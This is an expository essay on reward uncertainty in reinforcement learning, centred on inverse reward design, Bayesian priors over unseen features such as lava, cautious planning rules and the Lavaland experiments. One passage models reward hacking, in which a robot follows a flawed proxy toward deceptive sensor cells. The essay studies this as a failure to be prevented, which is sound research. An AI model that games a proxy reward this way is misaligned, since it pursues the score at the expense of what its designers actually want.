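# When the prior decides: reward uncertainty in situations the designer never imagined

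## Reward as evidence, and what a prior decides when the evidence is silent

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high score, which is calculated by a reward function. Designers write this function by hand or use human feedback to train a model that predicts the score, and they do so with particular situations in mind. Someone who tests a delivery robot on lawns and dirt paths will choose sensible scores for those surfaces, but those scores don't specify what the robot should do about wet cement.

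One response is to treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants instead of as the definition of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed this for hand-written rewards. The older field of inverse reinforcement learning similarly infers a reward function from people's behavior. An agent of this sort starts with a range of hypotheses about what people want, gives each a weight, and updates the weights as evidence comes in. Statisticians call the starting weights a prior. The prior matters less as evidence about a question accumulates, but when no evidence bears on the question, the prior determines the agent's answer and therefore what it does.

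### States, features and two reward functions

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (for a robot, where it is and what surrounds it), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once the agent acts, and a reward function. A policy assigns an action to each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. A trajectory is the sequence of states the agent passes through.

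Much of the work on this problem assumes a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of features, r = w · φ, where φ lists the features and w their weights. A feature is a measured property of a state or a route, such as the number of grass cells the robot crosses. Suppose grass has weight −2 and dirt −1. A direct route over three cells of grass and five of dirt scores −11, and a detour over nine cells of dirt scores −9, so the robot takes the detour. Neither route touches lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in both sums, and the robot takes the detour whether that weight is 0, −1,000 or +50.

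The true reward scores outcomes as the designer wants, but the agent never observes it. The proxy reward is what the designer writes down or what a model learns from feedback. A proxy can match the true reward on every training route and differ from it enormously on lava, and no test on those routes would expose the difference.

### Why more data may not help

Bayes' rule describes how to combine a prior with evidence. The prior P(w) is the probability the agent gives to the weights w before it sees any data. The likelihood P(D | w) is how probable the observed data D would be if w were the true weights. The posterior P(w | D) is the probability afterward, and it is proportional to the product of the two:

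P(w | D) ∝ P(D | w) × P(w)

The weights can be split into u, the weights on things that occurred in training (grass and dirt), and v, the weight on something that did not (lava). If the data would have been equally probable under every value of v, then for any fixed u, the likelihood multiplies the prior probability of each v by the same number. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one removes that number, leaving P(v | u, D) = P(v | u). Given the other weights, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as the prior, so it is completely prior-dominated. More demonstrations don't change this, because each one contributes another factor that is the same for every v.

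Econometricians have long faced this problem, since their models often contain quantities that no data set can determine. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, summed it up as "no Bayesian free lunch": a proper prior always makes the analysis possible, but for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, state the conditional version that the argument above relies on. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) describes how, for large samples, the data only locate the region of values that fit, and the prior determines the probabilities inside it.

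### The lava bet

A robot trained on grass and dirt reaches a kind of ground that never appeared in training. Crossing it is a shortcut that gains 2 units of reward, but with prior probability p the ground is harmful and crossing it also loses 10. Going around is worth 0, so the robot crosses if the expected reward of crossing, 2 − 10p, is positive, which is true when p is below 0.2. At p = 0.1 the expected reward is +1 and the robot crosses, while at p = 0.3 it is −1 and the robot goes around. More training on grass and dirt would not change p.

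The designer has no doubts about lava, but she never wrote down her view because lava never crossed her mind. For the same reason, she is unlikely to have chosen p with lava in mind. A convenient default is a bell curve centered on zero for every weight. It makes unknown ground as likely to be good as bad, so the average weight is 0, the shortcut is worth its full 2, and the robot walks in. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that a prior the designer gives an agent is simply an algorithmic component and part of what is being evaluated. They prefer a prior that expresses the designer's own uncertainty, including what they call specification uncertainty: she could in principle spell out her preferences, but has not yet put in the time. That is a sensible standard for judging an agent, but it does not give the agent a better p.

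If the prior links the unknown weight to known ones, evidence about the known weights can tell the robot something about the unknown one. Suppose a careful designer has a 0.5 chance of wanting the robot off unknown ground, and a hurried designer has a 0.1 chance. If the robot starts with probability 0.25 that its designer is careful, p is 0.2 and crossing is an even bet. The robot then observes that the proxy penalizes grass heavily, which careful designers do nine times as often as hurried ones. The probability of a careful designer rises to 0.75, p rises to 0.4, and crossing is now worth −2. Florens and Simoni describe this effect in general terms, noting that when parameters depend on each other in the prior, data about some can be informative about the rest. But p can't rise above 0.5 even if the robot becomes certain that its designer is careful, and both the 0.5 and the 0.1 come from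 the prior.

### Why uncertainty alone brings no caution

A robot that maximizes expected reward does not hesitate just because it is unsure about lava. Total reward is a sum, so the expected total under several possible reward functions equals the total under their average. It follows that a policy is optimal under an uncertain reward if and only if it is optimal for the mean reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) proves this by adapting an older result by Ramachandran and Amir, and *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives it in one line from the fact that value is linear in rewards.

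In the bet, a robot with p = 0.1 behaves exactly like one that is certain the penalty for the ground is 1, and like one that sees one chance in a thousand of a penalty of 1,000. All three cross for a gain of 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed a distribution over rewards, but noted that planning for the average would ignore the uncertainty in it, so they had their robot plan for bad cases instead.

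The equivalence assumes that the robot's beliefs don't change while it acts. If it can ask a human first, uncertainty matters. At p = 0.1, a robot that learned the truth before choosing would cross nine times in ten and otherwise go round, averaging 1.8 instead of 1, so an answer is worth up to 0.8. But the robot calculates that value from the same p, so a prior that is confident and wrong also makes asking look pointless. At p = 0.01, the answer is worth only 0.08, and even a small penalty for bothering a human would stop the robot from asking.

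### Judging options by their bad cases

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is motivated by the concern that maximizing expected return may not be enough where safety is critical. One standard it considers requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ under the posterior, a policy's expected return comes within ε of the best achievable. In the lava bet, with δ = 0.05, ε = 1 and p = 0.1, crossing has a 10% chance of falling 8 short of the best return, and going round has a 90% chance of falling 2 short. Neither choice qualifies without more evidence, which seems right. The standard is stricter than maximizing expected return, but it still relies on the prior for p, and at p = 0.04 crossing passes.

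Two older rules do without p and need only a set of reward functions that remain possible. Maximin picks the option whose worst case is best. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, write both compactly, with f for a policy (as a list of how often it visits each state and action) and r for a reward function in the feasible set:

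- maximin: choose f to maximize min over r of (r · f)
- minimax regret: choose f to minimize max over r of (r · g − r · f), where g is the best policy for that r

| Choice | Ground costs 10 | Ground is harmless | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | −8 | +2 | −8 | 8 |
| Go round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Both rules send the robot round. (If it may randomize, minimax regret has it cross one time in five, which caps the expected regret at 1.6.) If the shortcut is worth 6, the rules disagree. Crossing then has a worst case of −4, so maximin still sends the robot round. But the largest regret from crossing is now 4, against 6 for going round, so minimax regret has it cross. Regan and Boutilier favor regret for roughly this reason: maximin tends toward conservative policies, while a policy incurs regret only where another would have done better under the same reward.

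Even without p, the designer's assumptions still affect the result through the choice of which possibilities to include in the set. Suppose the gain is 2 again, but the set now includes the possibility that unknown ground carries a bonus of 50. Under maximin, the robot still goes round. Under minimax regret, it crosses, because going round could now forfeit 52, while crossing still risks only 8. Somebody has to decide whether +50 belongs in the set, and the training data provide no more evidence about that than about p.

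A middle course is to use probabilities only for what the data can inform. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, apply this to a central bank choosing a path of interest rates. In their method, the bank averages over the posterior for the parameters that the data identify and takes the worst case, in either losses or regret, over those they leave open. Credal sets, which replace a single probability distribution with a set of them, generalize the idea.

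### Three kinds of ignorance

The lava bet is an easy case because the robot has a feature for the unknown ground and lacks only that feature's weight. We call this an unseen feature. The sensors register lava and training contained none, so the robot can work out that it is unsure, and all the rules above apply.

If the robot has no feature for lava, its sensors register lava as something they can represent, perhaps dirt. The robot then scores the crossing with its well-tested weight for dirt and never uses p. Worst-case planning over the weights does not help if every hypothesis that fits the training data gives dirt the same weight.

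The remaining case is an excluded reward, where no setting of the weights matches the true reward. The prior then gives the true reward probability zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a robot that sees terrain as red, green and blue color values. Suppose grass is pure green, lava is pure red and the target is yellow, which is red plus green. Under a linear reward, the target's score must equal lava's score plus grass's. If training establishes that the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, lava must be worth +1.2. Evidence about grass and the target therefore determines lava's reward through the form of the reward function, and the robot becomes certain of a value with the wrong sign.

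A faulty likelihood can do similar damage. To infer a reward from behavior, an agent needs a model of how people's actions relate to what they want. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish ambiguity, where several rewards fit the same behavior, from misspecification, where the model of behavior is wrong. They think eliminating either is unrealistic, except possibly in very narrow domains. When several rewards fit equally well, the agent's choice among them depends on its prior. If the model of behavior is wrong, the agent can infer the wrong reward even with a good prior.

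### Why capable agents meet the problem more often

Ambiguity does no harm as long as every reward that fits the data leads to the same choices, which is often true in the training environment but can fail in new states. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that for several common kinds of data, including noisy demonstrations and comparisons of whole trajectories, even infinite data does not constrain the rewards of unreachable transitions. If the agent then moves to an environment where very different states are reachable, the learned reward depends mostly on inductive bias, the learning method's tendency to prefer some generalizations over others that fit equally well.

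Much smaller changes can be enough when rewards depend on where a step ends. Suppose that in training a step forward leads to spot A or spot B with equal probability, and the data determine only the step's average reward, which is 0. Rewards of 0 for both spots fit the data, and so do +100 for A and −100 for B. If the odds in deployment shift to 60:40 in favor of A, the step is worth 20 under the second pair of rewards but still 0 under the first.

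Greater capability widens the gap in two ways. First, an agent with more actions, longer plans or better tools can reach more states, but its training data stay the same. Schwarzer and colleagues guarantee their method only when the training states cover everything the agent can reach, and a data set that met this condition for a wheeled robot fails it once the robot can climb. Second, a stronger planner searches harder for high scores, so among unfamiliar states it tends to find those whose reward the prior overestimates. If a robot can reach a hundred kinds of unknown ground, each offering the same shortcut, it will enter as long as p is below 0.2 for at least one of them.

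A capable agent may also reason better, and it should extract more from any indirect hints about lava in its training data. But if the data are equally likely under every hypothesis about lava's reward, better reasoning won't change p. Only new evidence will, and one way to get it is to step onto the ground.

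## Inverse reward design: a robot meets lava its designer never mentioned

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a robot that would avoid unknown terrain without first having to enter it to learn whether it was harmful. Their robot reasons from the proxy reward and a model of the world that the designer wrote it for. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants her robot, Rob, to reach a pot of gold quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for grass, dirt and targets and tests it on maps that contain nothing else. When Rob is deployed, it finds lava between itself and the gold. The reward function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally drives straight in.

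Inverse reward design (IRD) treats Alice's reward function as something she said in a particular context. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand "some of the apples are red". Listeners usually conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Rob can likewise consider what Alice would have written if she had wanted something else. She would have written a different reward if she had wanted Rob to cut across the grass. But she could have written the same reward whether she loved lava or hated it, because she was thinking about maps without lava.

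### Working backward from the proxy

Satinder Singh and colleagues formalized the forward problem in 2010: choose the reward function that makes an agent behave best. *RDA* (2026), which presents an automated reward designer, writes a current version of it as

R* ∈ argmax over R of S(L(E, R), I)

Here L is a learning algorithm that turns an environment E and a reward function R into a policy, and S scores how well the policy follows an instruction I. Singh's group studied agents with limited abilities, which sometimes do better with a reward that differs from the true one. In IRD the designer is the one with limited abilities, and because she makes mistakes, the robot has to infer the reward she had in mind from the one she wrote.

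For that, Rob needs a model of how Alice picks a proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the better a proxy makes the robot behave in the training environment, as judged by the true reward, the more likely she is to write it. With w for the true weights, w̃ for the proxy weights and M̃ for the training world, the likelihood is

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

The vector φ̃ lists the feature counts to expect from a robot that follows w̃ in M̃ (so many cells of grass, so many of dirt), which makes w · φ̃ the expected true reward of using that proxy there. The number β stands for Alice's skill. At β = 0 she writes proxies at random, and at high β she nearly always writes one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior

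P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the same exponential added up (strictly, integrated) over every proxy she could have written.

In the earlier example, the direct route crosses three cells of grass and five of dirt, and the detour crosses nine cells of dirt. Suppose Alice has only two proxies to choose from, one for each route, and she picks the one that produces the detour. If the true reward is −2 for each cell of grass and −1 for each cell of dirt, the detour earns −9 and the direct route −11. With β = 1, she makes this choice with probability e⁻⁹ / (e⁻⁹ + e⁻¹¹), or 0.88. If grass is also worth −1, the direct route is better and the probability falls to 0.27. Her choice therefore favors the first hypothesis by a little over three to one. With β = 3, the ratio would be 21 to one.

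The inference goes badly wrong without the denominator of that fraction, Z(w). A hypothesis that added 100 to the value of every route would make the numerator enormous, even though it gives Alice no reason to prefer one proxy to another. Z(w) grows by the same factor, so the bonus cancels out.

### Two approximations

Computing Z(w) takes one line when Alice has two proxies. In general she has infinitely many, and Rob must solve a planning problem for each one to find out what behavior it would produce. He also can't ignore Z(w), as one often can with constants in Bayesian calculations, because it varies with w. Statisticians call this kind of likelihood doubly intractable.

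One approximation samples a finite number of proxies, plans with each of them once, and stores the resulting feature counts φ₁, φ₂ and so on. For each candidate w, Rob then computes

Z(w) ≈ exp(β w · φ_w) + Σ exp(β w · φᵢ)

where φ_w holds the feature counts of the best behavior under w itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that including this extra term helped. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests why: the largest term in a sum of exponentials is a reasonable stand-in for the whole sum, and φ_w supplies the largest term by definition. (The thesis also restores an exponential that the 2017 paper left out of this formula.)

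The other approximation adds up over trajectories in the training world instead of over proxies:

Z(w) ≈ (∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

This turns the problem into maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that assumes a demonstrator follows each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of that trajectory's reward. Rob plans with Alice's proxy in the training world, pretends she gave β demonstrations with the resulting feature counts, and infers her reward from them. The more Rob trusts her as a reward designer, the more demonstrations it pretends to have.

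### What happens to the lava weight

In a training world without lava, every trajectory has a lava count of zero. The consequences for the posterior are easy to trace:

1. Alice's proxy produces some behavior in training. Its lava count is zero, so the numerator exp(β w · φ̃) has the same value for every lava weight.
2. The constant Z(w) covers all the other proxies, including some that would send a robot rushing toward lava. In a world without lava, they too produce behavior with a lava count of zero, so Z(w) doesn't depend on the lava weight either.
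3. Both approximations inherit this. The sampled proxies and the best behavior under w all have lava counts of zero, and so does every trajectory in the maximum-entropy integral.
4. With the other weights fixed, the likelihood is therefore the same for every lava weight, so the lava weight is prior-dominated.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that rewards which produce similar behavior in training should count as equally likely. Strictly, Alice's proxy is equally probable under each of those rewards. The rewards themselves end up equally likely only if the chosen prior gave them equal probability.

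The proxy's lava weight has no effect on the inference either. Suppose Alice did think of lava, wrote in a penalty of 100, and then tested on maps without any. IRD evaluates a proxy only by the behavior it produces in training, and her penalty didn't change Rob's behavior on those maps, so Rob ends up exactly as unsure about lava as if she had written zero. That seems a real weakness, because a number she chose deliberately is surely some evidence about what she wants, even if she never tested it.

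The argument also works only if lava is missing from the whole training map, not just from the robot's route. Suppose the map has a third route, over five cells of dirt and one of lava, and Alice can choose a third proxy that would send Rob along it. With grass at −2, dirt at −1 and β = 1, Alice picks the detour with probability 0.88 if lava is worth −10. If lava is worth 0, the new route is by far the best, and she picks the detour with probability 0.02. Picking the detour now favors a lava value of −10 over 0 by about 49 to one, because she passed up the shortcut across lava.

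Rob therefore needs an accurate record of where Alice tested her reward. If the record wrongly showed lava on the training map, Rob would plan a route on that map using her proxy reward, which ignores lava. The route would cross the lava, and Rob would conclude that she approved of crossing it.

### Where the avoidance comes from

The evidence doesn't change the distribution over the lava weight, so Rob's route depends on its prior and how it plans. Rob draws a set of weight vectors from the posterior and plans by maximin, choosing the route with the highest worst-case score over that set. Suppose Rob can take a nine-cell detour, worth −9, or a shortcut over five cells of dirt and one of lava. If the prior spreads the lava weight evenly between −10 and +10, a large sample will contain a value close to −10. The shortcut's worst score is then about −15, and Rob takes the detour. If the prior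 spreads the weight only between −1 and +1, the worst score is about −6 and Rob drives across. A robot that maximizes expected reward drives across even with the wide prior, because the average lava weight is 0, so Rob needs both the wide prior and a cautious planner to avoid the lava.

The sample size matters too. If the prior gives lava a 10% chance of being harmful, all ten samples will show it as harmless about 35% of the time, and Rob will then see no danger. With fifty samples, this happens about 0.5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell's thesis relates the rule to value-at-risk, a financial measure based on a low percentile of the possible outcomes instead of the worst one. A larger sample reaches a lower percentile, so the number of samples affects how cautious Rob is, whether or not the designer intends it to. The same planner would also keep Rob away from unknown ground that happened to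 be very good.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world where Rob moves in four directions over grass, dirt, lava and target cells. In the simpler experiments, Rob has a feature for each kind of terrain, including lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, and the map generator made neighboring cells likely to match. The researchers picked proxies at random and measured the share of runs in which Rob entered lava.

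IRD with cautious planning entered lava in a smaller share of runs than a robot that optimized the proxy literally. The paper shows the results in a bar chart and doesn't give the numbers in the text. The chart's axis stops at 0.4, so even the literal robot missed the lava in most runs, as one might expect when lava covers a twentieth of the map.

The result supports the derivation, but the test was easy. It counted lava entries, not whether Rob reached the gold, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. The researchers also chose their planning method by comparing several on these same two simple tasks, which probably made the final results look slightly better. And the test maps contained the kind of surprise that the method handles best, a harmful terrain with its own feature.

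A second experiment modeled reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way the designer never intended. Rob now has two sensors that each report grass, dirt or target, and they always agree in training. According to the thesis, on the test maps one sensor reports lava as a target and the other reports it as grass, and Alice's proxy uses only the first. A robot that takes the proxy literally heads for the lava whenever it is closer than the real target.

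Since the sensors agree throughout training, Alice's proxy gives information only about the sum of their weights. Suppose a target is worth 1 and grass −0.2. A lava cell is then worth 1 if all the weight belongs to the sensor Alice used, and −0.2 if it all belongs to the other. Both hypotheses explain her proxy equally well, and a real target is worth 1 under both. The cautious planner therefore goes to the real target, where the sensors agree. In the experiment, the IRD robot entered the deceptive cells less often than the literal robot did.

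Rob has met each of these features before, but not in this combination. The prior alone still determines how credit is divided between the sensors. If the prior treated the second sensor as irrelevant to Alice's wishes, lava would stay at 1 and Rob would go in.

### One worst case per route, or one per step

A planner can look for the worst case in two places. It can score the whole trajectory under each sampled weight vector and keep the lowest total, or it can take the lowest score separately at every step and add those up:

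- whole trajectory: choose ξ to maximize min over w of w · φ(ξ)
- per step: choose ξ to maximize Σₜ min over w of w · φ(sₜ)

Suppose a shortcut crosses one cell of lava and one of ice, both unseen in training, and going around is worth 0. Rob has sampled two possible reward functions. In one, lava is worth −10 and ice +12, and in the other the values are swapped. If Rob uses the worst total for the whole trajectory, the shortcut is worth +2 under either sample, so Rob takes it. If Rob uses the worst value at each step, the lava and the ice each count as −10, for a total of −20, so Rob goes around.

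Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two rules, each with three choices of reference point (the outcome the planner scores as zero). The choice of rule mattered more than the choice of reference point, and the robot entered lava much less often under the per-step rule. They suspect that the small number of posterior samples explains this. To avoid both lava and ice, the per-step rule needs only one sample in which lava is bad and one, possibly different, in which ice is bad, whereas the whole-trajectory rule needs a single sample that has the worst case for every kind of cell.

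For example, suppose Rob draws five samples, and each of four unknown terrains has an independent 50% chance of being bad in each sample. There is an 88% chance that each terrain is bad in at least one sample, but only a 28% chance that all four are bad in the same sample.

So the per-step rule partly makes up for poor sampling by combining values from different hypotheses into a reward function that Rob may have no reason to believe in. If Rob had good evidence that lava and ice always offset each other, the shortcut would be worth +2, but Rob would still refuse it under the per-step rule. The rule does have a practical advantage, because it gives every state a fixed score that an ordinary planner can use, whereas the whole-trajectory rule needs special methods.

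### A separate proxy for each environment

Designers usually test a reward on several maps, and a change that fixes the robot's behavior on one can spoil it on another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and use IRD to combine them. Each proxy is evidence about the same true reward, so the likelihoods multiply:

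P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w, M̃ₙ)

They called this independent reward design. They tested it with 30 people in a grid world with five terrains, and with 60 people using a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Participants saw the path they were supposed to produce and adjusted sliders until the robot followed it. Independent design took 51.4% less time on average than tuning one reward for all environments at once, and led to 69.8% less regret in environments the participants had not seen. Showing people the right path made the task easier than real reward design, in which the designer has to work out what good behavior looks like.

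Part of the gain came from the inference alone. When Ratner and colleagues also treated the single jointly tuned reward in the grid world as evidence, regret fell, though not as far as with separate proxies. The advantage of separate proxies was clearest when each map held three or four of the five terrains. With two terrains per map the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five the designer still had to handle all the trade-offs at once. Maps on which few reward functions produced the right path took people longer but led to lower regret, because finding a reward that works on such a map rules out more hypotheses.

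Rob learns about the terrains on each map, so five maps can cover more terrains than any one of them. A terrain that appears on none of them keeps its prior, however many proxies the designer writes. Ratner and colleagues also had the robot plan with the posterior mean, because they wanted to make rewards easier to write, not to make the robot cautious. Lava would therefore get its average value under the prior.

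Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the designer's mistakes on different maps are unrelated. If Alice misjudges grass in the same way every time, the formula counts one mistake five times and puts a high probability on the wrong reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted this problem in the original model, which doesn't account for systematic errors.

### When language models write the proxy

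*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses "IRD" in a newer sense, for a process in which a language model proposes reward functions, usually as Python code, a learning algorithm trains policies on them, and the results guide the next round. Some of these methods grade the trained policies with a benchmark score for the task. A proxy from such a search fits Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' assumption better than Alice's does, because the search selects it for the behavior it produced in training. But the search is just as uninformative about anything the training environment lacked. A language model might well add a lava penalty unprompted, because the text it was trained on contains plenty about lava, but inverse reward design would disregard that penalty just as it disregards Alice's.

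Other recent work keeps parts of IRD. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, keep every set of reward weights consistent with a person's stated preferences between trajectories, and narrow the possibilities with further questions. If none of those trajectories involves lava, the range of possible lava weights stays as wide as it began. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies caution during training instead of planning, by weakening learning updates where the proxy is likely to be far from the true reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) drops IRD's central idea and assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy doesn't depend on the environment. A robot built on that assumption can't attribute a missing lava penalty to the lack of lava in training.

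The forum post *risk averse batch active inverse reward design* adds a step in which the designer answers questions, and it introduces new features partway through. While the reward was still uncertain, its cautious planner earned less reward than an ordinary one, but the rewards along its routes varied less across the hypotheses about the true reward.

### Demonstrations without mud

The same reasoning works without a written proxy. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) infers a distribution over a language model's objectives from its behavior, partly because a single estimate would hide how many objectives fit that behavior. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) does something similar for a ground robot. A person drove the robot around part of a simulated village, almost entirely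 on asphalt and away from the grass. The test routes included mud, which was absent from that part of the village.

Ellis and colleagues allowed each of the three terrain weights to be −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gives 64 possible reward functions. One version of their method started from a nearly uniform prior that excluded only reward functions with three equal weights, and another started from a prior that favored some terrains over others. After learning, they measured the entropy of each weight's posterior on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (completely unsure). A weight with an entropy of 0.99 or more would be set to −2, the lowest value, and any other weight would be set to its posterior mean. For comparison, they trained a standard maximum-entropy learner. Its mud weight stayed at the starting value of 0, so it ranked mud above grass, which had a weight of −0.304.

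| Reward model | Mud weight | Time in mud, route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly uniform prior | −0.687 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Informed prior | −1.253 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximum-entropy learner | 0 | 31% | 17% | 90% |

Staying out of the mud made route 2 much longer, averaging 436 with the nearly uniform prior compared with 267 for the maximum-entropy learner. It did not make route 3 longer.

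Ellis and colleagues credit the robot's use of its uncertainty, but their figures suggest the prior was responsible. The entropy for mud was 0.981 with the nearly uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one. Both are below 0.99, so the rule for uncertain terrain never applied, and mud got its posterior mean. The four permitted values average −0.5, and the ban on equal weights lowers mud's mean further. The demonstrations put asphalt almost certainly at 1, the top of the range, so mud can't also be 1 if grass is. Mud therefore ended up below the middle of the range, although nobody had driven through it.

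A stricter threshold of 0.95 would have triggered the rule for mud, but with the nearly uniform prior it would also have given −2 to grass, whose entropy was 0.974. The method's uncertainty about grass was almost as high as its uncertainty about mud, even though the driver had kept off the grass. The method could represent uncertainty about mud only because it had a feature for mud, and in these runs the simulator labeled every patch of terrain correctly.

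## Hazards for which the robot has no feature

In the Lavaland tests described so far, Rob received a label for each type of terrain, including lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this unrealistic, since a designer who never thought of lava would be unlikely to have built a lava detector. In a harder pair of tests, they removed the labels. Rob instead receives 50 numbers for each cell, which stand in for raw sensor readings. The numbers are drawn from a 50-dimensional bell curve (a multivariate Gaussian) whose average and spread depend on the terrain. Two cells of grass therefore look similar but not identical. Lava has its own average, and no lava appears in training.

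Alice wants a target to be worth +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2. Since Rob can't see terrain types, she has to attach these values to the readings, and the researchers gave her two ways to do it:

- **Raw readings:** she collects 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target, and fits a linear regression that predicts the reward from the 50 numbers.
- **Classifier:** she trains a program that sorts each cell into grass, dirt or target, and attaches the three values to its outputs.

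With raw readings, IRD and cautious planning kept Rob out of the lava about as well as when it had a lava feature. With the classifier, every method, including IRD, did much worse. The paper again gives the rates only as bars, on an axis that runs to 0.8 for these tests and 0.4 for the labeled ones.

### New readings and familiar mixtures

A smaller example shows why raw readings can be enough. Suppose Rob has four sensors. Grass gives 1 on the first and 0 on the others, dirt gives 1 only on the second, and a target gives 1 only on the third. Training fixed the first three weights at −0.2, +0.1 and +1. The fourth sensor read 0 throughout training, so its weight is prior-dominated, and the prior allows anything from −5 to +5.

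Lava now gives 0.5 on the dirt sensor, 0.5 on the target sensor and some amount c on the fourth. Its reward is 0.55 + c × w₄, and the range of possible rewards depends on c:

| Lava's reading on the fourth sensor | Lowest possible reward | Highest possible reward | Cautious choice between lava and dirt (+0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.45 | 5.55 | Dirt |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.80 | Lava |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Lava |

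In the first row, Rob has no name for lava, but the reading is unlike anything from training, and the worst case is bad enough to keep Rob away. In the last row, lava looks like a blend of dirt and target, so Rob scores it as a blend, and widening the prior on the fourth weight would not change the score.

With 50 sensors, the first row is much more likely. The averages of three known terrains span at most three directions out of 50. If lava's average pointed in a random direction, about 94% of its squared length would lie outside that span. This favors IRD, but real hazards may be harder to distinguish from known terrain, as black ice is from wet asphalt in most of what a camera measures.

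Noise in training also makes very large weights on the fourth sensor less likely. If dirt cells vary a little on that sensor, a very large weight would make some of them far more valuable than others, and Alice would have written a proxy that sent Rob to collect those. She didn't, so lava stands out only if its reading lies well beyond the usual variation.

The choice of units has a similar effect. If an engineer rescales the fourth sensor so that lava reads 10 instead of 1, and keeps the same prior on the weight, the range of rewards becomes ten times as wide. This changes how cautious Rob is about lava, probably without the engineer noticing.

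### What the classifier throws away

The lava from the first row has a conspicuous reading on the fourth sensor, but the classifier has to label it grass, dirt or target. Lava is worth +1 if the label is "target" and −0.2 if the label is "grass". A value of −4.45 is no longer possible, even if the classifier outputs probabilities, because any weighted average of the three labels' values lies between −0.2 and +1.

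A single classification error can be enough to lead a robot that follows the proxy literally into lava. If the classifier labels a lava cell "target" 10% of the time, a map with ten lava cells has a 65% chance of containing at least one that is mislabeled this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give this as the reason the literal robot did worse in the classifier test.

IRD had a less direct problem. Its hypotheses were still linear rewards on the raw readings, but the training behavior Rob reasoned from now came from planning on classified terrain. Classification is not linear, because the label flips all at once as a reading drifts from dirt toward grass. Rob therefore had to find linear rewards that reproduced the behavior and work out how uncertain to be about them. When Alice used regression, her proxy was already linear in the readings, which made finding those rewards much easier.

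A robot whose own hypotheses used only the classifier's labels would end training with no uncertainty about lava. That is a good reason to keep the raw readings available for inference, even if a classifier makes the reward easier to write.

### Uncertain, or confidently wrong

Raw readings help only if some linear function of them comes close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this condition by requiring the prior to give weight to the true reward or a reasonable approximation of it. Their example of a failure is terrain encoded as red, green and blue values. This is the earlier case in which Rob became certain that lava was worth +1.2.

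Adding one feature, red multiplied by green, would fix that example. It is 1 for the yellow target and 0 for pure red lava and pure green grass. With r, g and p for the weights on red, green and the product, training establishes that g = −0.2 and r + g + p = 1, so r + p = 1.2. Lava's reward is r, which could still be +1.2, with p = 0, but could also be −10, with p = 11.2. Lava's reward is therefore prior-dominated again, and a cautious planner with a wide prior stays away. However, every added feature means another weight to learn from the data, so Rob will also hesitate over safe ground.

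Caution works when the posterior is wide enough to include the bad possibilities. When the posterior is narrow and wrong, the worst and best cases are both +1.2, so a maximin planner and an ordinary one both drive into the lava. More training data of the same kind only makes Rob more certain. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell found a similar effect in a setting where a robot decides whether to follow a person's orders. If the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot keeps taking suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely.

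### Teaching the robot what it is missing

A robot that is confidently wrong can still get a warning if a person does something its hypotheses can't explain. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) bases a method on such warnings. In its example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and a person pushes the arm aside. The robot has features for keeping the cup upright and for height above the table, but none for distance from the laptop, so no setting of its weights can explain the push.

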